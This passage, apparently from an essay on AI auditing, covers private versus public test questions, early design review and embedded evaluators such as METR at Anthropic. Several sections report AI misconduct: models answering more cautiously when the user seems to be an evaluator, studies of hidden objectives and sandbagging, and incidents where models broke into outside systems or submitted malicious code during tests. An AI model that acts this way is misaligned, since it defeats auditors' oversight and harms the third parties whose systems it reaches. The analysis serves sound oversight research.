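Aobdia's comparison with inspectors' judgements showed that abnormal accruals are a weak measure of audit quality, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. British companies' audit committees also had to report more about their own work from about the same time, which could explain some of the improvement. Neither study suggests that fuller reports made audits worse.

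In *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?*, Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023) found that companies had already disclosed most of the risks that auditors described, which is one reason investors might not react. Readers of AI audits start with much less information. Staufer and colleagues found that reports rarely explain even how the auditors were chosen and paid. Readers could therefore learn more from a fuller report in AI than they did in British finance, and the expectation gap might narrow, though both would still depend on a sound test.

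### Tests that can be recognised

Car makers used to know the official American emissions test in detail. A car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road the software turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars had the software.

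Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. The published limit helped by giving them something to compare their readings with. The fraud depended on the test being predictable, not on the limit being public. After the fraud came to light, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would add road-like tests and wouldn't tell car makers what they were.

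An inspector can also keep the date secret, but the people under inspection will know once the inspector arrives. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared older patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during surprise inspections between 2008 and 2012 with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, against 7.21 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in every 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

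The hospitals didn't choose the dates, so healthier patients are unlikely to explain the difference. Staff probably took more care while inspectors were in the building, though the researchers couldn't identify what staff did differently. The inspections apparently saved lives for a week, but they also meant that inspectors saw slightly better care than usual.

In a randomised trial across Danish hospitals, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) found that unannounced inspections detected no more problems than announced ones. Some faults, such as a missing procedure or an unsuitable building, are hard to correct before a visit even with plenty of notice. Surprise should matter most for behaviour that can change quickly, as software's can.

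AI models can act differently depending on who seems to be watching, even if no one programmed them to. In August 2026 the non-profit evaluator Transluce reported results from giving frontier models the same tasks while changing only the apparent identity of the user (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to give more cautious answers and to reason longer and more critically. The effects were small on average.

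Even a small average effect could matter if it were concentrated in the risky cases that auditors care about most, and the average alone can't show whether it is. The difference is also becoming harder to notice. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but that newer models' reasoning no longer does.

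The finding doesn't show that models intend to deceive auditors, because a model might just have learned that some kinds of people want more careful answers. But an auditor who measures caution would still get a misleading figure if the model were less cautious with ordinary customers.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Steinhardt objects that reviewing random samples of real use doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors can use samples of ordinary use to check whether the behaviour seen in tests is typical, and designed tests to look for rare dangers.

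### Private questions under public criteria

One compromise is to publish the criteria and the reports but keep the test questions private and change them regularly. A hiring-tool auditor could announce that women and men with equal qualifications must receive similar scores, then test this with a confidential set of invented applications. A frontier developer would know which kinds of request its model must refuse, but not the wording of the test requests.

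Private questions can expose narrow preparation for public ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular public set in style and difficulty. Some models were up to 8 per cent less accurate on the new problems, and the models with larger drops tended to be better at reproducing the public problems. The strongest models of the time showed little sign of narrow preparation, so private questions may change some companies' results much more than others'.

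A private test can still measure the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI companies compete for users and investment partly through their scores on 13 benchmarks. Each benchmark gave different weights to six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. The paper measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and how well the model served the users whose needs were closest to that benchmark. Switching from public to private questions narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three.

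The gap widened because the private versions of those benchmarks gave more weight to abilities that companies had already developed. Suppose a model scores 60 on medical knowledge and 80 on reasoning. It would score 67 on a public medical test that is 65 per cent knowledge and 35 per cent reasoning. If the private version happens to be split evenly between the two, the model would score 70, although it is no more useful to a doctor.

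These results are weak evidence about real audits. Dave and colleagues decided in advance how much the private tests would differ in content from the public ones, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. When they gave the private and public tests the same weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. The simulation also combines several ways of preparing for a public test, so it can't show how much secrecy helps against any one of them. It does suggest that auditors should check whether the private questions cover the same ground as the published criteria.

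Outsiders can't easily make that check while the questions are secret. An auditee that fails may suspect unfair questions, and a pass may only mean that the questions were easy. The auditor could show the current questions to an independent reviewer and publish them after it stops using them. Secret questions can also leak, as the inspection board's plans leaked to KPMG, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers may be able to read every question an auditor sends. AVERI's pilot with Google used secure hardware to prevent this, but few audits do.

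Even when questions are private, a model may also recognize signs that it is being evaluated and respond to them, much as Volkswagen's software responded to laboratory tests. Nor would private questions have fixed New York's problems with pooled data, missing data and unpublished reports.

### An experiment with public and private questions

Auditors could measure preparation and recognition in the same study. They would write a large set of questions to fit the published criteria, publish a random half and keep the rest private. Because the split is random, the two halves should be equally difficult and cover the same ground. After developers release new models, the auditors would put both halves to each model twice, once as identified evaluators and once through ordinary customer accounts. This invented example shows what the share of safe answers might look like.

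| | Asked as an evaluator | Asked as a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 90% | 80% |
| Private questions | 75% | 65% |

Here preparation for the public questions adds 15 percentage points and recognition of the evaluator adds ten. An auditor who used only private questions would remove the first error but still overstate the model's safety by ten points. Detecting a smaller effect of preparation, such as a difference between 85 and 80 per cent, would take roughly 900 questions of each kind (with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level).

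If several generations of models scored the same on the public and secret halves, auditors could publish all their questions and let outsiders check them. If models scored higher on the public half, the case for secrecy would be strong. Auditors would also need to compare the results from each half with the faults users later reported, since a test can be hard to prepare for and still fail to predict harm.

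Questions about published results need a different study. New York could require every large employer to file either its audit, with its own ratios, or a signed statement that the law doesn't apply, and then inspect a random sample of the statements. If the filed ratios were much worse than those on employers' websites, this would confirm that employers withhold bad results. The city could then publish all the audits itself, so employers couldn't choose what the public sees. If the two sets of ratios were similar and inspectors found few false statements, the small number of published audits would mostly reflect how few employers the law covers.

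## Whether review during design catches what a later audit misses

New York's hiring audits and Europe's platform audits examine systems that people already use. Review during design could prevent some of the harm that these audits find, but only if reviewers can foresee it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, identified the main difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018). Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, gives a political reason for this. By the time a technology's harms are clear, many people have an interest in keeping it and resist attempts to control it.

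Both halves of the dilemma apply to a hiring tool. While the vendor is still choosing its training data, it can design the tool to predict how well people do the job instead of copying managers' past decisions. But it can't yet know that some employers will interview only the 20 highest scorers. Two years later a reviewer can see who got interviews, but by then employers have built their recruitment around the scores.

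Early review matters more when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't recall the copies if it later finds a fault. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can restrict it soon after finding one. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that remain easy to correct, since people will keep failing to foresee their effects. A reviewer who followed this advice would spend less time predicting harms and more time asking how the developer could reverse each decision.

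To add much to a later audit, early review also has to catch faults that companies would not fix after the audit. In the earlier example of 100 serious faults, a later audit alone led companies to fix 15, leaving 85. Suppose reviewers remove 20 during design. If companies would have fixed none of those 20 after the audit, they still fix 15 others, and 65 faults remain, 20 fewer than with the audit alone. If the 20 include all 15 that companies would have fixed, 80 remain, only five fewer.

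### Whether late faults cost more to fix

The usual economic argument for early review is that faults cost much more to fix later in a project. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, state that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix if testers find it than if designers do. A popular set of ratios also puts the cost of a fix during testing at 15 times the cost during design, and after release at 60 to 100 times. Laurent Bossavit's research note *Rubric* traces those ratios to notes for a 1981 IBM training course, with no known project data behind them. Mökander and Floridi's figure may have a different origin.

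In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested whether faults take longer to fix when found later. They used data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time in minutes. Design faults took a median of 11 minutes to fix during design review and 13 during testing of the whole system. Requirements faults took 13 minutes during the first review and 24 during system testing, but repair times varied so much that this difference could easily be chance. The only clear rise was for planning faults, which took three times as long to fix when developers found them while testing individual components. Older studies had reported increases of up to 100-fold before delivery.

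Early review may still be useful despite these results. Most of the projects were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. They all followed a method that makes developers check their work at every stage, and developers removed 44 per cent of faults before coding. Those checks may have caught the faults that would have become expensive to fix. Menzies and colleagues also compared different faults found at different times, not the same fault found early and late, and their data end at delivery. About a quarter of the faults were in documentation, where a late correction is unlikely to require many other changes.

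Computer Things (2021), a software newsletter, calls the research on this question poor and contradictory but tentatively concludes that some faults do cost more to fix when found late. It cites an analysis in which the faults that took six days or more to fix included unexpected interactions between features and poor overall system performance. Such faults tend to come from the design. If the newsletter's conclusion is right, an early reviewer should concentrate on a few structural decisions. For a hiring tool, the reviewer would first ask what the tool predicts and from what data.

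Delay can also harm people before a fault is repaired, even if a late repair takes no more work than an early one. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 50 applicants a week, and the fault takes ten minutes to repair whether a reviewer finds it before or after launch. If the reviewer finds it six months after launch, the tool will already have wrongly rejected about 1,300 people. Early review can therefore be worthwhile even when late repairs are easy, provided that the reviewer could have foreseen the fault.

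### What impact assessments changed

Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to assess the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, and most countries now have similar rules. *The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) reviewed research on these assessments and found that they appeared to have limited influence on the design and approval of projects, mainly because they ran alongside the decisions instead of feeding into them. *Environmental Impact Assessment* (Jay, Jones and colleagues, 2007) also described their influence on decisions as relatively weak. A review that is officially early can therefore still come after the important decisions.

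Assessors also struggled to predict environmental effects. In *How Accurate Are Environmental Impact Predictions?*, Buckley (1991) compared measurable predictions in Australian assessments with the actual effects and found that their average accuracy was 44 per cent. The predictions were least accurate when the damage was worse than expected, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

A privacy impact assessment is a review of how a planned system could expose or misuse personal information. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies and found that evidence on how well these assessments work in practice was still scarce and partly contradictory.

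*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares two American departments that planned to use radio chips to identify travellers and were legally required to assess the privacy risks. When the State Department assessed its new passports, it paid little attention to the risk that strangers could read the chips. Outsiders who saw the published plan caught the problem, and the department added protections after public criticism. The Department of Homeland Security, which had privacy experts with standing inside the organisation, took privacy more seriously. The comparison suggests that in-house expertise may help explain why the results of early reviews differ, but two cases can't establish the cause.

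### Early review of AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposes giving early review more influence by tying it to data access. The proposal is for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of scans from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). A team that wanted to train an AI system on the scans would first write down how the system could help or harm people, then discuss this at a workshop with patients and members of the public. A committee would consider the assessment when deciding whether to grant access to the scans. The team would publish the assessment and revisit it as the project changed.

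The committee could refuse access to the data, a power most AI auditors lack. But the Ada Lovelace Institute designed this process without testing its effects. According to techUK's *Event round-up*, the researchers drew on a literature review and 20 interviews. The institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) is a sample version that the institute expected to revise once teams had tried it.

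Experimental evidence addresses a narrower question, whether a tool can help people think of more harms. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes software that works alongside the program people use to write instructions for a language model. The software shows news reports of related AI failures and uses a language model to suggest who might use the planned product, whom it could affect and how it could hurt them.

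The researchers randomly assigned 42 Google employees to start with Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide based on existing methods. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, possible harms from an email summariser. They then used their assigned aid on a different product before listing harms from an article summariser, again without help. People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms the second time, and users of the simpler version listed 3.00 more. The written guide made almost no difference.

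Seven raters who didn't know which aid people had used judged the extra harms to be about as likely and as severe as before. However, the raters barely agreed with one another, so the finding that quality stayed the same is weak. For example, three of them rated how likely a wrong summary was to damage a journalist's reputation, and they gave it 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale.

Before using Farsight, most participants began by thinking of technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them began with the people who might use the product. But the last task came straight after the training, so Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the habit lasted. They also didn't follow any product to see whether its design changed. Several participants complained that the software gave them no way to deal with the harms it showed, and one said this made them anxious.

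Mökander and Floridi observed the drug maker AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI governance in late 2021, and interviewed 18 people. An outside firm reviewed the company's procedures and examined selected projects in depth, judging them against AstraZeneca's own principles. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of staff and auditors' time, even though it included no technical tests of AI systems.

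The audit had some effects before it began. Managers discussed the principles with their teams because they knew an audit was coming, and departments set up ways to show that they followed the principles. A late audit can therefore prompt earlier review if people expect it. But one employee worried that preparing for the audit was distracting from its purpose.

The auditors also had trouble seeing early decisions that other companies had made. When they asked about the training data for a purchased system, an employee said that AstraZeneca had tried to get the data and failed. AstraZeneca also had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on its departments to suggest projects to examine.

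Mökander and Floridi state that they did not measure the audit's effects on AI systems. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's research studentship, though the university administered it. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), a later paper written partly by AstraZeneca staff, says the company got valuable feedback from the audit, but this is the company's own judgement.

None of this work measured whether early review prevented harm. The Farsight experiment counted the harms people listed, the AstraZeneca study described how an organisation prepared, and the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a process. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed AI products with and without early review to see which did less harm.

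### When outsiders test frontier models

The developer of a frontier model makes important decisions throughout the model's life, so there is no single design stage. The stages in this table can overlap, since a company may use one version internally while it trains the next.

| Stage | What is still easy to change | Where outside testing falls |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The data, the training goals, whether to continue | Rare |
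| Internal deployment | What the model may do and which systems it can reach | Limited, though two companies have promised more |
| Run-up to release | Safeguards and the release date | Invited tests, often short |
| After release | Filters and access, unless the weights are public | Most assessments |
| Updates | Whether to make the change | Repeat tests of some versions |

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use, so they begin after release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place evaluators inside their companies and give them access to models before deployment. Kalkar and colleagues point out that having too little time could still limit the quality of these evaluators' work.

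*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute planned to test models in three tiers. Quick automated tests would take one or two weeks to run and report. If these raised concerns, experts would examine the model more closely for another one or two weeks. Serious concerns would lead to a third round, lasting several weeks, in which specialists might try to break the safeguards or measure how much the model helped people with a dangerous task. If "several" means three, the whole sequence takes five to seven weeks. An evaluator with three weeks before release would have to stop early or guess which tests to skip.

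In practice, evaluators may get even less time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test some models, compared with several months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can save a lot of time on tests that evaluators already know how to run, but it helps less with finding abilities that nobody expected.

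The AI Security Institute reduced the time pressure by designing its tests and drafting the format of its report before it received a model. It also considered testing mostly on an earlier "proxy" version similar to the one the developer would release. This would give evaluators more time, but nobody had settled how similar the two versions must be. If later training adds a dangerous ability, even a careful test of the earlier version will miss it.

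Two more months of testing before release protect customers during those months, but if the company is already using the model internally, they don't protect anyone whose systems the model can reach from inside the company. To address that risk, the review would have to be finished before internal deployment starts, or even before the first test that gives the model tools.

### Harm before release

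Several incidents in 2026 showed that this risk is real. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reported four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

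*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a similar problem in one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. An Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project, although the institute says no harm resulted. The testers had left internet access on.

The people whose systems were at risk hadn't chosen to use the models, so even the earliest review would have missed the danger if it covered only the product a developer offers its customers. The test environment needed its own review. Before each of Anthropic's tests, someone outside the test team could have tried to reach the internet from inside the environment, which would probably have exposed the error. In the institute's case, a reviewer would have had to question a deliberate choice and ask what the model might do with its access.

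Earlier outside testing could find dangers sooner, but the institute's experience suggests that it could also create more opportunities for an accident unless evaluators meet the same security standards as developers. Each additional evaluator with a powerful model needs a secure place to run it.

### Findings with an expiry date

Early findings also go out of date. The AI Security Institute lists changes that could make new tests necessary, such as giving a model web search, training it further for a particular field or letting it handle longer inputs. Some of these changes happen outside the company, such as the release of better software for running AI agents.

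Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators reassess a system whenever its model or surrounding technology changes, and that verification continue after deployment through monitoring of incidents and real use. They also describe a federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, that would require assessments of large developers every six months. Illinois will require them once a year.

To illustrate how much the interval between audits could matter, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each week that a change makes an audit's main conclusion unreliable. The chance that the conclusion still holds is 0.95²⁶, or about 26 per cent, after 26 weeks and about 7 per cent after a year. On average, the latest conclusion would be reliable 57 per cent of the time with audits every six months and 36 per cent with yearly audits. More frequent audits help, but a reader still wouldn't know whether the conclusion held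 on a particular day.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when an important one fails. An auditor might conclude that an agent can't reach customers' records as long as it runs the tested version, has no internet access and needs a person's approval to open a file. If the company later removed the approval step, the finding would lapse that day, even if the next audit were ten months away.

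Under the proposal, auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new release or serious incident would prompt an extra review. Automated monitoring would track what changes fastest, such as how the model responds to requests and how the company has configured it.

The developer will usually be the first to know that a condition has failed, and it has a reason to keep quiet if customers rely on the finding. Auditors would therefore need to see the relevant changes themselves, or have a contract that penalises the developer for failing to report them. If the conditions are so strict that every small update cancels a finding, customers will learn to ignore the notices. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about warnings during design, citing clinicians who ignore medical alarms when most of them require no action.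 But if the conditions are too loose, a finding could remain in force after the system has become dangerous.

Continuous review partly resolves Collingridge's dilemma, because people no longer have to foresee everything at the start. But it works only if the developer can still make changes when a finding expires. A hospital that depends on an AI system may keep using it after its audit expires, unless the hospital has kept another way to do the work.

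### A study that could settle the question

A large company or health service with many AI projects could test early review directly. Every project would receive the same number of hours of outside review. In a random half of the projects, reviewers would spend some of those hours during design and the rest just before launch, while in the other half they would spend all of them just before launch. Without equal hours, early review could look better just because the projects reviewed early had received more review.

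A year after launch, a separate team that didn't know which projects had received early review would look for serious faults in all of them and collect reports of harm. The researchers would also have to follow the projects that never launched. If early reviewers persuade teams to abandon the worst ideas, a comparison of launched products alone would miss the reviewers' most important effect. It would also miss any good projects they stopped.

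If 30 per cent of products reviewed only before launch had a serious fault a year later, detecting a fall to 15 per cent would take about 120 projects in each group, and a fall to 20 per cent about 290 (with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level). Few organisations have that many projects, so several might have to take part. A less demanding trial could compare teams that used a tool such as Farsight with teams that didn't, since participants needed less than half an hour with it.

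Researchers could use old projects to test sooner whether reviewers can foresee a system's faults. They would give reviewers the original design documents for systems whose faults are now known and ask for the ten most serious risks. The reviewers shouldn't already know the systems, or they would be remembering the faults. The limit of ten matters because a reviewer who listed hundreds of risks would be right about some of them by chance. If reviewers rarely named the faults that later hurt people, the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's harms early, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, would be a serious problem for AI. Money would then do more good in monitoring after launch.

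There are too few frontier developers for a trial comparing whole companies, but developers can save copies of a model at intervals during training. Evaluators could run the same tests on each copy and on the finished model, in a secure environment, to find when each dangerous ability first became visible. If tests on copies from halfway through training usually gave good warning of these abilities, outside testing could start then, long before the rush to release. If the abilities mostly appeared in the last few weeks, early tests would give false reassurance, and evaluators would do better to insist on more time with the finished model before the company starts using it.

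## Whether an auditor can work inside a company and stay independent

Outside evaluators have to work inside a developer's company, often for weeks or months, to test a model before the developer starts using it. They need unreleased models, internal records and engineers' time, which are easier to get while relations are friendly. They also share an office with the people whose work they are judging. This closeness helps evaluators find faults, but it may make them less willing to report what they find.

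### What access buys

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to a model's weights. An auditor who can only send prompts has to guess which ones will make the model misbehave. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, and can retrain a copy of the model to see whether it still has an ability that it refuses to use. Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results, which help auditors decide where to look.

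They suggest protecting trade secrets by having auditors work in secure rooms or use an interface that runs white-box tests without revealing the weights. Auditors therefore don't always need to work inside the company to get deep access. Their argument rests on earlier research, and they didn't compare audits with and without deep access.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the objective of pleasing its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Then they trained it to cater to some of those preferences, and it began catering to others it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general objective. They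 also trained it not to reveal that objective.

Four teams that didn't know what was wrong with the model had three days to find out. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and failed.

With just one team in the black-box group, the result could easily be luck. If exactly one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance it would be the black-box team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the exercise can't show which helped more. The training data contained the invented documents, so a team that searched it could find the objective explained in plain words. The training data probably wouldn't contain such an explanation for an objective that arose by accident.

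Later tests were less encouraging about what auditors can learn from a model's internals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones did, even with access to the models' internals. Briefly training a model on the task brought out hidden abilities, but it sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, which could lead to false alarms.

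*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent's ability to audit 56 models with planted behaviours. The agent did best with tools that sent a model many varied prompts, and tools for reading the model's internals helped less. Training data and permission to retrain a model may therefore be more useful to an evaluator than the weights alone, and a contract for "full access" should mention both.

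Some systems can hardly be tested from outside, such as the software developers use to monitor their own AI agents, which customers never see. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities.

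### Evaluators move in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. Other companies and governments would need a way to check that a developer had slowed down. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. OpenAI made a similar promise the same month.

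Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace and have access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them. According to Krywko, the categories in Amodei's essay were security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information. Amodei ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable. But "proprietary" could cover most of what an evaluator learns about how a company trains its models.

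Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic, meets that standard better than Accenture, which Anthropic pays. But any embedded evaluator depends on the company operationally to some degree, because it works with the company's tools and records.

These terms are better than METR's earlier ones in that they gave Anthropic less power over what METR published, though Anthropic used that power much more. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

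### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's first big study with this kind of access examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI. If models help build their successors, they could improve faster than people can assess their risks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, before Amodei's essay. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their work came to nearly 140 working days, compared with 18 for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI.

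METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable ways of analysing them gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up and called this figure substantially uncertain.

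Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items. METR published its main conclusions and a table describing what it had to leave out, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

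The assessment also showed what an evaluator can learn from a company's private documents. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

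The number two matters here because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the company's doubt on the point that mattered most. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission.

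Anthropic still controlled a lot of the work. It could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, so the public still can't verify how much it uses for safety. The cancellation doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, because METR had not reached a conclusion.

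### Friends, numbers and redactions

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and end up among people who are "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because an auditor with a million documents may be no better off than one with none. This makes it harder for auditors to stay independent, since they can become friends with the people they interview.

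Some of these ties existed before METR moved in. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. During the acceleration study, one METR team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

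METR's published record doesn't look like the work of a captured evaluator. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI would automate research, and judged its evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR criticised the redactions and wording of the August report. In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and it may well have been right. But a captured evaluator could also criticise a company's methods without ever challenging its overall conclusion, so these reviews don't establish whether METR would challenge a company when it thought a risk was high.

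The objection to redaction has more support so far. Chiodo believes that a company has "already lost the game" on safety if it reserves the right to redact in its first proposal. Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Anthropic replies that some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, and that the best alternative to publishing it is to let outsiders see it and report their reasoned conclusions. After METR's assessment, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster.

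That is a serious reason, since a report meant to reduce the danger of rapid progress shouldn't speed up that progress. But the same details would be valuable to Anthropic's competitors even if publishing them were safe, and an outsider can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argued before the November assessment that nobody can tell whether evaluators did a good job if they report only an overall judgement (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). If evaluators normally publish their evidence and methods, a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. METR's assessment fell short of this standard because METR did not have the right to publish the evidence.

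### Boeing's representatives

American aviation relied on insiders long before AI companies did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve some designs on its behalf. At Boeing, roughly 1,500 employees had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA generally appointed these employees individually until 2005, when new rules let manufacturers choose and manage them.

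Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, faulty sensor data led a program called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found several cases in which Boeing's representatives knew of a problem and didn't tell the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic.

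In 2016, Boeing carried out an internal survey of employees who approved designs for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee obtained the survey and made it public in 2019, and news stories about the crashes often cite the 39 per cent figure as if it covered Boeing employees in general. The questions covered the respondents' work in general, so the results can't show that pressure caused the failures on the MAX, but they gave Boeing a warning two years before the first crash.

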